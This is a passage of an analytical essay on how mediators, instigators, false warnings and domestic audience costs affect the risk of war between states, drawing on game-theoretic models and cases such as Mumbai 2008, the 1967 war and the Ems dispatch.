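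The timing fits their theory, in which provocateurs act when their own country's leader is dovish but might still be frightened into a hawkish response. Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012) contrasts Mumbai with the Pakistani army's incursion at Kargil in 1999, which no terrorist attack preceded. On this view, the ISI had no need to provoke India before Kargil because the army was going to act anyway. The contrast gives the theory some support, but insurgents were fighting in Kashmir throughout the 1990s, so it is hard to call the period before Kargil free of provocation.

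The states' responses fit the model less well. When militants attacked the Indian Parliament in December 2001, India mobilised and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to face India. Both sides were hawkish, as the model predicts, although no war followed. After Mumbai, India suspended peace talks but neither mobilised for war nor struck Pakistan. Shivshankar Menon, then India's foreign secretary, later wrote that he had pressed for immediate retaliation but came to think restraint was right, because an attack would have united Pakistan behind its army and weakened its new civilian government.

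During the attack, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Zardari with war, and Pakistan put its air force on alert. American officials contacted the real minister, who denied making any threat, and the alarm passed.

Baliga and Sjöström note that Indian officials clearly distinguished Pakistan's civilian government from the ISI. They cite this to show that a provocation can inflame a conflict even when everyone knows a third party is behind it. But in 2008 the distinction gave India a reason not to punish the government the attackers wanted to undermine.

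The model allows several explanations for India's restraint. India's leaders may have been committed doves, or they may have expected Pakistan to ignore the provocation too. Or the two countries' acts may have been substitutes, since both have nuclear weapons and a war between them could be ruinous. Baliga and Sjöström's 2019 paper points towards this last explanation, because it mentions Mumbai alongside Khrushchev's support for Cuba as a challenge made despite the damage a war could do. An observer in 2008 could not have known in advance which, if any, of these explanations was right. India did not always hold back, and it struck Pakistan after a later attack, in 2025.

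## Mediators and other outside sources of information

Outsiders often carry information between governments in a crisis, as American officials did after the hoax call to Zardari in 2008. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) cites figures showing that mediators took part in 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46% of those from 1990 onwards. But a state at risk of war has reason to doubt what an outsider tells it, because the outsider usually has interests of its own.

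### Why states ignore mediators who only want peace

After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to mediate. He sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight if there was no negotiated settlement. Galtieri replied that the British would not fight. Haig's warning was true, and *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) explains why it failed.

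In Kydd's model, a mediator has its own evidence about B's resolve, which may be wrong. If A believes the mediator, a report that B is soft raises the risk of war and a report that B is tough lowers it. A mediator that only wants peace will therefore call B tough whatever its evidence shows. A knows this, so it ignores the report even when B is tough.

In the earlier example, A gambles on a low offer if it thinks B is more than 43% likely to be soft. Suppose A thinks B is 50% likely to be soft and the mediator's evidence is right 70% of the time. If the mediator reports honestly, A gambles only when it hears that B is soft and otherwise makes the safe offer, so the risk of war is 15%. If the mediator only wants peace, A ignores it and gambles, so the risk is 50%.

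Now suppose that war would cost the mediator 0.1, and that it values A's share of the prize β times as much as A does. When its evidence suggests that B is soft, an honest report is worth 0.7 × 0.85β + 0.3 × (0.6β − 0.1) = 0.775β − 0.03 to the mediator, while calling B tough is worth 0.65β. The mediator therefore does better by being honest when β is at least 0.24. A mediator that cares about A's share a quarter as much as A does will admit that B looks soft, so A can believe it when it says that B is tough. β also has an upper limit, because a mediator that cared far more about A's share than A did would urge A to gamble even when B looked tough. That limit is 2.8 here, so few mediators would exceed it.

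Kydd thinks Viktor Chernomyrdin, Russia's envoy, succeeded in Belgrade in June 1999 because Russia sympathised with Serbia. When the Russians warned Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, he could assume that they would not urge him to give way without good reason. Kydd acknowledges a rival view, that Russia no longer shared Milošević's aims and that the invasion threat was unimportant. Nearly three months of bombing had also given Milošević reasons to settle.

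The argument implies that good mediators are rare, because the people who know B best are often B's friends. Haig's long association with British officials let him judge British intentions well, but it also made him sympathetic to Britain and so useless to Argentina.

### When impartial mediators can be credible

In this example, a mediator that only wants peace lies because its evidence about B might be wrong. If it were certain that B was soft, it could say so without endangering peace, since a soft B accepts the low offer. Better evidence therefore reduces the bias a mediator needs to be credible. If its evidence were right 90% of the time, it would have to care about A's share only 6% as much as A does. Robert Rauchhaus, who defines bias differently from Kydd, showed in 2006 that an impartial mediator with its own information can be credible under some conditions.

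In 2006 Kydd also published a model of trust building, in which A needs to know whether B will take advantage of its restraint. A mediator that wanted restraint above all else would vouch for any state, so its assurances would convince nobody. But an even-handed mediator that did not want either state exploited would have reason to warn A about a hostile B. In the earlier game of restraint, an exploited state loses 1 and a normal state that exploits its rival gains only 0.5, so a mediator that cared equally about both would rather they both acted as hawks than that one exploited the other. A mediator that favoured B might vouch for it falsely, so in this model bias towards the other side is the main obstacle.

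### Mediators who know only what the two sides tell them

Kydd's mediator has its own source of information. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, study a mediator who can learn about each side's resolve only from the sides themselves. If A would believe the mediator, a soft B has the same reason to lie to the mediator as to A. If A would not, B can safely tell the mediator the truth, but it won't influence A. Fey and Ramsay prove that when the uncertainty is about the costs of war and either side can refuse a settlement, such a mediator can achieve nothing that direct talks could not, whatever the mediator wants and however many rounds of talks it holds.

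Their example of a mediator who did have something to add is Robert Gates, whom the United States sent to India and Pakistan during the 1990 crisis. He shared American intelligence and war game results with both governments and told them that neither would benefit from a war.

The evidence for the theorem is suggestive. Fey and Ramsay reanalysed data on 688 disputes between 1937 and 1984. Arbitration and conciliation made a dispute significantly more likely to end (coefficient 0.68), while simple go-betweens had no significant effect (coefficient 0.39). But the standard error on the go-between estimate was 0.46, so go-betweens may have helped just as much. In another study, 212 students took part in a simulated border crisis between Ecuador and Peru. Only mediators who could offer rewards and punishments improved the players' results. However, pairs with a mediator who only relayed messages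 reached agreement more often than pairs with no mediator, which the theorem would not predict.

Mediators can do more when the two sides are unsure of each other's strength. In Hörner and colleagues' model, each side confides in the mediator, which then withholds part of what it learns. Suppose each state is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong state always beats a weak one, and war destroys 30% of the prize. In direct talks, a state that admits weakness to a strong rival gets only 30% of the prize. To stop weak states from claiming to be strong, talks must end in war in 80% of the cases where both claim strength, so the overall risk of war is 20%.

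A mediator can reduce that risk to 12.5%. When one state is strong and the other weak, the mediator proposes a 0.7–0.3 split five times out of eight and an equal split three times. It also proposes an equal split half the time when both are strong. A strong state that is offered half therefore can't tell whether its rival is weak, and has no reason to prefer war. A weak state is more willing to admit that it is weak because it may still get half. The mediator must be willing to walk away the other half of the time when both claim to be strong, even though war will follow, because otherwise weak states would have too little reason to be honest.

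Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested this arrangement in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, using a computer as the ideal mediator. Players were more honest with the computer than with each other, but they avoided conflict no more often than players who talked directly. This is partly because a strong player who is offered half is indifferent between accepting and fighting, so fighting becomes the better choice if even a few weak players lie.

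### An informant who wants war

Kydd assumes that the mediator prefers a settlement to war. An instigator prefers war, so in the example it would always tell A that B was soft.

| What the source wants | Report if B looks soft | Report if B looks tough | Can A rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace only | Tough | Tough | No |
| Peace and a good deal for A | Soft | Tough | Yes |
| Peace and a good deal for B | Tough | Tough | No |
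| War | Soft | Soft | No |

To influence A, an instigator would have to pass for a source that favours A and seem to know something A does not. Suppose A thinks B is 30% likely to be soft and intends to make the safe offer. If a trusted source that is right 70% of the time reports that B is soft, A's estimate rises to 50% and A gambles. If A's estimate started at 10%, the source would have to be right at least 87% of the time to make A gamble. A friend of A with such good access to B's secrets would be as rare as a good mediator, and A might well ask how it learned them.

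Modest doubts about the source's motives are enough to protect A. If A starts at 30% and thinks there is more than a 19% chance that the source is an instigator, the report is no longer enough to make it gamble. This assumes that A thinks about the source's motives, which the players in Evdokimov and Garfagnini's experiment mostly failed to do.

A second source helps if it is independent. Suppose B is actually tough and A also has an honest source that is right 70% of the time. When that source is right, it will contradict the false report, A's estimate will return to 30%, and A will make the safe offer. If the second source repeats the first, it adds no information, but A may mistake it for confirmation.

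Checking reports against what happens later limits how often an instigator can succeed. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that the source is an instigator, gambles on its report, and finds that B is tough. An honest source would make this mistake 30% of the time and an instigator every time, so A's suspicion rises to 27%, and the same report would not persuade it again. The check comes too late if a single message is enough to start a war, but it matters where war would take many steps, as in an arms spiral.

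An instigator could instead build a reputation with true reports and lie later. It would sometimes have to tell A that B was tough, which would help keep the peace in the meantime. A record of accuracy is better evidence of a source's access to information than of its intentions, since a patient enemy would also tell the truth at first.

### Persuading with selected evidence

A source can also influence A without lying, by choosing what to investigate. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor and a judge who both think there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty. The judge will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the tests and witnesses but must report the results in full. His best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminating result then makes the judge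 50% sure of guilt, so she convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and understands how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

The judge is 50% sure of guilt in 60% of cases and certain of innocence in the rest, so her average belief in guilt is still 30%. Evidence may raise or lower the belief of any rational listener who understands how it came about, but the average over all possible results must equal the belief the listener began with.

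The same method could be dangerous in the bargaining example. If A thinks B is 30% likely to be soft, A makes the safe offer and there is no war. An investigation designed to cause war could raise A's estimate to the gambling threshold 70% of the time and reduce it to zero otherwise. B would be tough in four sevenths of the cases where A gambled, so the overall risk of war would be 40%. If A's estimate began at 10%, no investigation could raise the risk above about 13%.

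An instigator would rarely be able to do this. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender cannot distort or conceal a result once it is known, and the listener knows how the sender obtained it. A secret informant could suppress inconvenient results, and a listener who expected that would discount the rest. The listener must also be able to define the possible states of the world. Tadepalli, who applies the model to persuasive AI in *Bayesian persuasion*, expects this to be practically impossible in most cases. The limit on average belief also does not protect a government that is wrong about its source. If A mistakes an instigator for an honest friend, false reports can shift the average of its beliefs as well as spread them out.

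### Do biased or informed mediators do better?

Burcu Savun (2008) used a mediator's diplomatic missions, trade and alliances with the disputants to estimate how much it knew about them. Fey and Ramsay report her results, in which the predicted chance that mediation succeeds rises from 1.4% for a mediator with no such information to 6% with a little and 40% with a lot. *Third party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* (2020) also finds that diplomatic knowledge of the disputants makes a significant difference. These results fit the theory, but trade and alliances give a mediator influence as well as information, and Savun's measure cannot fully separate the two.

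The evidence on bias is mixed. Isak Svensson's *Bargaining, Bias and Peace Brokers* (2007), which covers conflicts within states between 1989 and 2003, finds that mediators who favoured the government made a negotiated settlement more likely, while those who favoured the rebels had no significant effect. Svensson attributes this to a commitment problem. Governments fear that rebels will break an agreement, and a mediator on the government's side can ease that fear. His finding therefore supports biased mediation but does not confirm Kydd's account of why it works. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, which covers 1989 to 2005, finds that agreement is more likely when mediation efforts are balanced between the two sides.

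In Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between states from 1918 to 1988, which Kydd cites, challengers did worse when they were allied to the mediator. This is what we would expect if a friendly mediator can persuade its own side to concede. But Kydd admits that many of these mediators were great powers, which could have used rewards and threats instead of information.

All such comparisons are difficult because mediators choose their cases and disputants choose whether to accept mediation. Mediation will look less useful than it is if disputants turn to it only when direct talks have failed, and more useful if mediators avoid disputes they expect to fail in. Savun models this choice and finds that the best-informed mediators also have a 56% predicted probability of becoming involved, against less than 1% for those with no information. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection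 Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute tend not to volunteer, and that biased mediators are relatively ineffective. His evidence for the second claim is qualitative. If he is right, biased mediators may be common because they have more reason to step in, even if others would do better.

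## Fear of surprise attack, and why preemptive wars are rare

An instigator could start a war by warning a government that a rival is about to attack, rather than by making the rival look weak. If striking first brings an advantage, a government that believes the warning may attack even though it would much prefer peace.

### He thinks that we think

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this danger in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). He imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, the householder may shoot because he expects the burglar to think this, and so on.

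Schelling found that between two calculating players, this reasoning does not make a small fear grow until someone fires. Suppose each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, being surprised at −0.5, and a war that both start at once at 0. Suppose also a known probability P that the rival will attack without good reason, perhaps through irrationality or error. This game has the same structure as Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game of restraint, and waiting is better as long as P is below 0.5.

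If P is 20% for both sides, each knows the other has no reason to attack out of fear, and the risk stays at 20%. If one side's P is 80%, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first side, expecting this, attacks too. Fear therefore either leaves the risk unchanged or makes war certain. In Baliga and Sjöström's Hobbesian trap, by contrast, a 20% risk grew to a third because neither leader knew how costly the other found aggression.

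Fearon raises the same objection to this explanation as to spiral arguments. If each state would attack only because it fears the other will, the two should be able to talk it over. But neither can rely on the other's assurances when either might have hidden aims, because a state with such aims would give the same assurances.

Schelling describes two ways in which each side's fear can still increase the other's. The first is through nervousness, when each man becomes more likely to shoot as he grows more frightened and each can see the other's fright. The second arises from an imperfect warning system, even without emotion. Such a system may miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber. A government that grows more afraid of missing an attack will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear, and a reason to act on weaker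 evidence too.

### When no settlement is safe

Fearon treats first strikes as a commitment problem in the bargaining model. In his example, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot. Expecting to meet again does not solve the problem, because a man who has been killed cannot retaliate.

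Let pf be A's chance of winning if it strikes first, and ps its chance if B does. A will keep to a settlement only if it gets at least pf − cA, and B only if A gets no more than ps + cB. So no settlement satisfies both sides if pf − ps exceeds cA + cB.

With the earlier costs of 0.1 and 0.15 and no advantage to striking first, the bargaining range was 0.25 wide. If A's chance of winning is 0.7 when it strikes first and 0.5 when B does, A needs a share of at least 0.6 and B will allow it at most 0.65, so the range is only 0.05 wide. If the chances are 0.8 and 0.5, A needs at least 0.7 and B still allows at most 0.65, so no division satisfies both. Some peaceful divisions would still leave both better off than war, but under any division at least one side would do better by attacking first.

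Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars. European leaders in 1914 overestimated the value of striking first, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks first-strike advantages more likely narrow the bargaining range and so make other obstacles harder to overcome.

The argument also applies only to weapons or terrain that improve the attacker's odds. A larger advantage for the attacker does not always leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, the states' welfare first falls and then rises as the attacker's advantage grows, though they do best when defence is much stronger than attack.

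A narrow bargaining range makes a government more likely to attack on a false warning. Suppose A holds 0.62 of the prize, a share that both states prefer to starting a war. In the 0.7 and 0.5 case, A gets 0.6 if it strikes first and 0.4 if it is struck. It would lose only 0.02 by attacking needlessly but 0.2 by waiting when B is about to strike, so it attacks if it thinks the chance of a strike by B is above 9%. A smaller first-strike advantage raises that threshold steeply.

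| A's chance if it strikes first | A's chance if B strikes first | How likely B's attack must seem before A strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | More than 9% |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | More than 41% |
| 0.62 | 0.58 | More than 71% |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | Even certainty is not enough |

### Counting preemptive wars

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for preemptive wars among the interstate wars since 1816. He counted a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. According to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), he found only three: the First World War, China's attack on United Nations forces in Korea, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

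Reiter argues that preemptive wars are rare because leaders know a crisis can tempt both sides to strike, so they use diplomacy to get out of it. Striking first can also make a state look like the aggressor and lose it the support of allies. In October 1973 Israel's leaders received an accurate warning of an Arab attack and believed it, but did not strike first. RAND attributes this to fear of the diplomatic consequences and to confidence that Israel could absorb the first blow.

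According to an article published by the Carnegie Council, preemptive wars are also rare because states can seldom be sure whether a rival's preparations are aggressive or defensive. In Schelling's story, doubt about the burglar's intentions makes shooting more likely, but governments seem more often to wait when in doubt, perhaps because few expect the first blow to destroy them.

Van Evera objects that there have been more preemptive wars than Reiter counts, and that even a few matter because they were so destructive. The count also cannot show how leaders would behave if striking first gave a much larger advantage than it usually has.

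Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, estimates that between 19% and 33% of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 were preemptive or preventive, with 29% as the best figure. He used existing databases that record which state attacked first and which states wanted to change the status quo, and did not study leaders' motives war by war, so his estimate conflicts with Reiter less than it first appears to.

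| Who attacked whom | Wars | Preemptive or preventive? |
|---|---|---|
| A satisfied state attacked one that wanted change | 15 | Yes |
| A satisfied state attacked another satisfied state | 2 | Probably |
| A state that wanted change attacked another such state | 9 | Possibly |
| A state that wanted change attacked a satisfied state | 53 | No |

The 15 wars in the top row make up the 19%, and adding the next 11, which are doubtful, gives 33%. Lindley used relative power to choose a figure in between. Attackers in the bottom row held 70% of the two sides' combined power on average, compared with 45% for those in the top row, which suggests that the top-row attackers did not fight at a time of their choosing. From the power figures for the 11 doubtful wars, Lindley estimated that about eight were also defensive, making 23 in all.

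Most of the gap between the two counts arises because Lindley combines preemptive and preventive wars. Reiter's three wars would be about 4% of Lindley's 79. If Reiter is right, at least 20 of Lindley's 23 must be preventive or misclassified. Lindley admits that his data contain nothing about how imminent a threat was, so he cannot separate preemption from prevention. His rule also classes the Vietnam War as preemptive or preventive, because the databases treat the United States as the attacker and North Vietnam as the state that wanted change. But it leaves out any state that wanted to change the status quo and attacked a satisfied rival mainly out of fear.

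### The false report of May 1967

The war of 1967 is the standard example of preemption, and it began with a false report. Syria and Israel had been clashing over water, border zones and Palestinian raids. On 7 April Israeli aircraft shot down six Syrian fighters, some of them over Damascus, and in May Israeli leaders made threatening statements about the Syrian government. On 13 May the Soviet Union told Egypt, Syria's ally, that 10 to 12 Israeli brigades had gathered on the Syrian border. *May 1967* (2017), a post on the Middle East Journal editor's blog, names the source as the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vladimir Semenov, who expected an attack between 17 and 21 May.

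Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, sent his chief of staff to Damascus to check. On 15 May the general reported seeing nothing to confirm the story, but Egyptian troops were already moving into Sinai. Nasser did not call them back. He then demanded that UN peacekeepers leave Sinai, and on 22 May he announced that he would close the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. He estimated that the closure made war more likely than not. Israel had long regarded such a closure as a cause for war, and some of its leaders also feared an air strike on the Dimona nuclear reactor.

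Israel still waited three weeks. The prime minister, Levi Eshkol, at first refused to mobilise the reserves for fear of provoking a war. He remembered how angrily Washington had reacted to Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, and he hoped that American diplomacy would reopen the straits. By June that hope had faded, the United States seemed less opposed to an attack, and Moshe Dayan, who favoured one, had become defence minister. The cabinet voted for war on 4 June. The next morning the Israeli air force destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground, and soon did the same to Syria's.

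The Soviet report helps explain why the crisis began in mid-May, but does much less to explain why it ended in war. Nasser responded to it by sending troops to deter an attack on Syria, not by striking first. Israel knew the report was false and attacked because of what Egypt did next. Exposing the falsehood after two days made little difference, because by then Nasser had other reasons to continue. Jordan had accused him of hiding behind the UN peacekeepers, Syria was pressing him to honour a defence treaty, and a public retreat would have been humiliating.

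Historians disagree about how close war already was. *An Inevitable Conflict* (Karsh, 2017) calls another all-out Arab-Israeli war "a foregone conclusion" whether or not the warning had been sent. *Inadvertent War* (Scheideler, 2013) summarises Janice Stein's view that neither side wanted war at the start and that both lost control of the crisis. In this account, Nasser first asked for only some of the peacekeepers to leave, and the UN secretary-general, U Thant, made him choose between all and none. Israel's long hesitation fits Stein's view better, though it doesn't rule out a war some years later.

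Moscow's intentions are also disputed. Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez argue that the Soviet Union engineered the war. Middle East Forum's *The Soviets’ Six-Day War* finds this plausible, but quotes the historian Michael Oren as saying he has found no documents to support it. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the June 1967 Six Day War*, a volume based on newly opened archives, argues that Moscow did not intend to start a war. The Egyptian sources in Elbahtimy's *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War* suggest that the outbreak surprised Moscow.

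On either reading, 1967 is a poor example of successful manipulation. If Moscow did not want war, it badly misjudged the effect of its own message, even though it was a superpower with close ties to Egypt and Syria. If it did want war, the result was still bad for it, because its allies lost Sinai and the Golan Heights within a week. The Soviet Union had also given several similar warnings over the previous year, and none had led to war. This one had more effect partly because it was more specific and came after real Israeli threats, which Moscow did not control.

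### Preemptive strikes in the laboratory

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) tested whether people attack out of fear when neither side can gain by attacking. Simunovic's thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, describes the rules. Two strangers each see a red button on a screen. If neither presses it before time runs out, both receive the highest possible payment. A player who presses it loses a little money, and the other player loses more and can no longer press.

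Nearly half of the players attacked when both had a working button, but only one participant in 26 did when the opponent had no button. This suggests that players attacked out of fear, since a spiteful player could have attacked a defenceless opponent just as easily. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) confirmed with 176 participants that fear led to attacks and spite did not. Players in both studies were no more likely to attack a member of another group than one of their own, though the groups were artificial and had no history of conflict. In another 2016 experiment, Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk found that defensive motives also led to preemptive aggression between groups.

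These results count against Schelling's account, in which calculating players would not have pressed the button. But the game's rules make fear more likely to lead to a strike, because players cannot talk, investigate or call on allies, and a strike always disarms its victim. People may also decide differently when they act for a group. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) found that a potential threat in a group version of the game made people feel intense fear, and also hope, but did not change how they behaved.

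### What a false warning would need, and what delay does to it

A false warning can cause a preemptive war only if the government that receives it thinks that striking first matters a great deal, that it can strike in time, and that doing so is worth the political damage. It must also decide to attack before it finds out that the warning is false.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 1% chance that an attack is imminent. It then receives a warning from a system that detects nine in ten real attacks and gives a false alarm one time in twenty when no attack is coming. Its estimate rises to 15%, which is enough for A to strike in the top row of the first table but not in the other rows. If a separate check that would detect four in five real preparations then finds nothing, the estimate falls below 4%. In this example, a short delay to make the second check is enough to prevent the war.

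Whether a government can safely wait depends on its forces. Schelling (1960) argues in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that accidents and mischief by third parties cause wars only through leaders' decisions, and that only the urgency of striking first could rush leaders into such a decision. Second-strike forces, which can survive an attack and retaliate, reduce that urgency. They include missiles in hardened silos or submarines, and bombers that are dispersed or kept in the air. Relying on early warning also deters an attacker, but if weapons must be launched within minutes to survive, leaders must choose between acting on a possible false alarm and risking the loss of their forces.

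In Schelling's first example, a state could tolerate up to a 50% risk of attack. If both sides are protected so that a surprise attack succeeds only 40% of the time, the limit rises to 80%. A state can therefore be safer if it is less able to surprise its rival. Schelling compares this to two distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

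Some danger remains even when both sides have secure forces. If a false warning puts both on high alert, each may be safe from surprise only while it stays on alert, so whichever stands down first is exposed. Schelling therefore wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to prepare ways of standing down together, including observers who could confirm that neither side was getting ready to attack.

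## Public anger and the cost of backing down

A leader may suffer politically at home for standing down, even when it is militarily safe. Writers often conflate two such pressures. One is public anger at the enemy's actions, which even a leader who has said nothing faces. The other is audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then backing down, which dep
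 on the leader's own words and actions.

### A price that rises as the crisis lasts

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate, and audience costs grow as the public confrontation goes on.

In the earlier example of a soft or tough B, suppose A publicly demands a border that would leave B with 0.25, B publicly insists on 0.35, and each week of confrontation adds 0.02 to what each leader would lose by backing down.

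| | A's leader | Soft B's leader |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Give way at once | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Give way after six weeks | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Give way after eight weeks | 0.49 | 0.09 |

At first, A and a soft B would both accept either border rather than fight. After six weeks B would rather fight than give way, so A should give way if it realises this. After eight weeks neither will give way.

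Rising audience costs also make resolve easier to judge. A soft B that expects to give way should do so early, when backing down causes less public anger, so the longer B holds out, the more likely it is to be tough. Audience costs can therefore prevent a war by correcting a false belief about resolve, or cause one by making it too hard for both leaders to back down before either has learned enough about the other. Fearon concludes that the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, so he expects democracies to signal their intentions more clearly.

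*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) fits a model of this kind to data on real disputes. It finds that higher audience costs lead a state to start more disputes but result in more peace overall. An outsider who raised a government's audience costs would therefore not necessarily make war more likely.

### What people punish in surveys

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence that audience costs exist. Tomz asked Americans to judge a president's response to an invasion abroad. Some read that the president stayed out, and others read that he threatened to send troops and then did not. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat, and the penalty grew with the level of escalation.

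These two presidents differ in more than consistency, because only one of them threatened force. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) separated people's reaction to making a threat from their reaction to breaking it, and found that people punish leaders for both. Experiments like Tomz's may therefore overstate how much people care about consistency.

Tomz also did not compare the political damage from backing down with the damage from going to war. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, measured presidential approval after every possible outcome, including war, in two large experiments with representative samples. They found that a president can lose so much approval by backing down that even a war he will not win looks better politically.

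Autocratic leaders can face audience costs too. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* reports two survey experiments in China, where citizens disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing, so a leader who chooses words carefully can satisfy an angry public without committing to fight.

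A good excuse also makes it easier to back down. In a survey experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz (2009), audience costs shrank dramatically when the president could point to new information that made backing down prudent. The Reagan administration dropped a threat to Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there. A leader who makes a threat because of a false report can likewise cite the error as a reason to retreat.

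### Few crises turned on empty threats

Historians and political scientists who looked for audience costs in real crises found little sign of them. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) reviewed crises since 1945, including 54 that involved the United States. It found no clear case in which a public opposed force before a threat and then punished its leader for not carrying out the threat, which would be the clearest evidence for the theory.

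The Suez crisis of 1956 should have been an easy case for the theory, but hardly anyone objected that the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, had failed to carry out his threat. Critics attacked him for using force and for misleading Parliament. Britain and France had given Egypt 12 hours to pull its troops back from the canal and let British and French troops in. When Egypt refused, they bombed its airfields and landed a small force, but stopped within days when the United States threatened to cut off credit to Britain. In September, 49% of British respondents had opposed an ultimatum and 34% had supported one. After the ceasefire, 53% thought it was right to accept it and 34% wanted to continue fighting. Eden resigned in January for health reasons, and his party increased its majority at the next election.

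Leaders also avoid making such threats. Snyder and Borghard cite an older study of twentieth-century crises, which found no threat going beyond a leader's existing commitments. Most leaders left the time, place and form of their response vague. This caution suggests that they fear a penalty, and defenders of the theory argue that it makes audience costs hard to observe. Snyder and Borghard reply that leaders avoid empty threats mainly because such threats are bad policy.

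Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), after studying about a dozen crises. Slantchev replied that Trachtenberg was partly criticizing a claim that is not part of the theory, which does not specify which kinds of government can generate audience costs. Trachtenberg's choice of cases is a more important limit for understanding the causes of war. He chose crises that, in words quoted in the course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, "were settled without war", so his sample would exclude any crisis in which audience costs trapped both sides into fighting.

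Where Snyder and Borghard did find audience costs, the public was already hawkish and had pushed the leader into making the threat, so in practice audience costs tend to add to existing anger. Before President Kennedy warned the Soviet Union in September 1962 not to put offensive missiles in Cuba, 70% of Americans already wanted tougher action against the island. When the missiles turned up, he regretted the warning, and he later agreed with his brother that he would have been impeached if he had done nothing. He would probably have been in trouble even without the warning.

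### How an attack changes opinion

An attack might make people less willing to fight, because it shows that resistance will bring losses, and decades of American polling have found that casualties reduce support for wars. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, tested whether an attack makes people more willing to fight, using 1,761 Americans recruited online. All of them read about a dispute with China over American military operations in the East China Sea. One group read nothing more. A second read that China had shot down an American plane and killed the pilot. A third read that a Chinese plane had made dangerous passes at an American plane and just missed it, and a fourth read that the Chinese plane had hit the American one and killed the pilot. A fifth read that a pilot had died when his plane crashed in a storm.

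Among people who read about an attack, 64% were willing to use force to back American claims, compared with 40% of those who read about no incident. The share willing to accept some military deaths rose from 27% to 38%. These effects were six to ten times as large as the effect of telling people that the United States had the stronger forces in the area.

A deliberate attack gives people good reason to become more resolved, because it reveals that an enemy is hostile. The collision was included to rule out this explanation, since it involved the same Chinese behaviour as the near miss and differed only by chance. Support for force was still higher after the collision, at 58% against 46%. Willingness to accept economic losses also rose, but the increases in tolerance for deaths and for the risk of war were not statistically significant. The death in the storm had no effect. Dafoe and colleagues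 conclude that people were defending their country's honour and its reputation for standing firm.

People can support force without wanting war. Even after the attack, only 6% would press American claims whatever the risk of war, and avoiding a deadly conflict was the respondents' most important concern overall. They were also judging an imaginary attack by a known culprit. In real cases, people may become angry before there is proof. Americans were outraged when the battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour in 1898, although nobody knew whether Spain was responsible.

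Hostile words can have a similar effect. Gottfried and Trager (2016), in *A Preference for War*, found that leaders are sometimes most popular when they divide a disputed good equally. But when a foreign leader used bellicose language, people saw compromise as forced on them, and political incentives shifted towards war. The same terms could therefore become harder for a leader to accept.

### The Ems dispatch

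The Ems dispatch of July 1870 is a famous case of an insult leading to war. France had objected to a Prussian prince's candidacy for the Spanish throne, and on 12 July the prince withdrew. The French ambassador then approached King Wilhelm in the spa town of Ems and asked him to promise never to support such a candidacy again. Wilhelm refused. He later sent an adjutant to tell the ambassador that the prince had confirmed his withdrawal and that there was nothing more to discuss.

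*Original and Edited Versions of the Ems Dispatch (July 13, 1870)* prints the report of this meeting next to the version Bismarck gave to the press. Bismarck left out the king's explanation and the news that the prince had confirmed his withdrawal. In his version, the king simply refused to see the ambassador again and had "nothing further to say" to him. Crowds demonstrated in Paris, and France declared war on 19 July.

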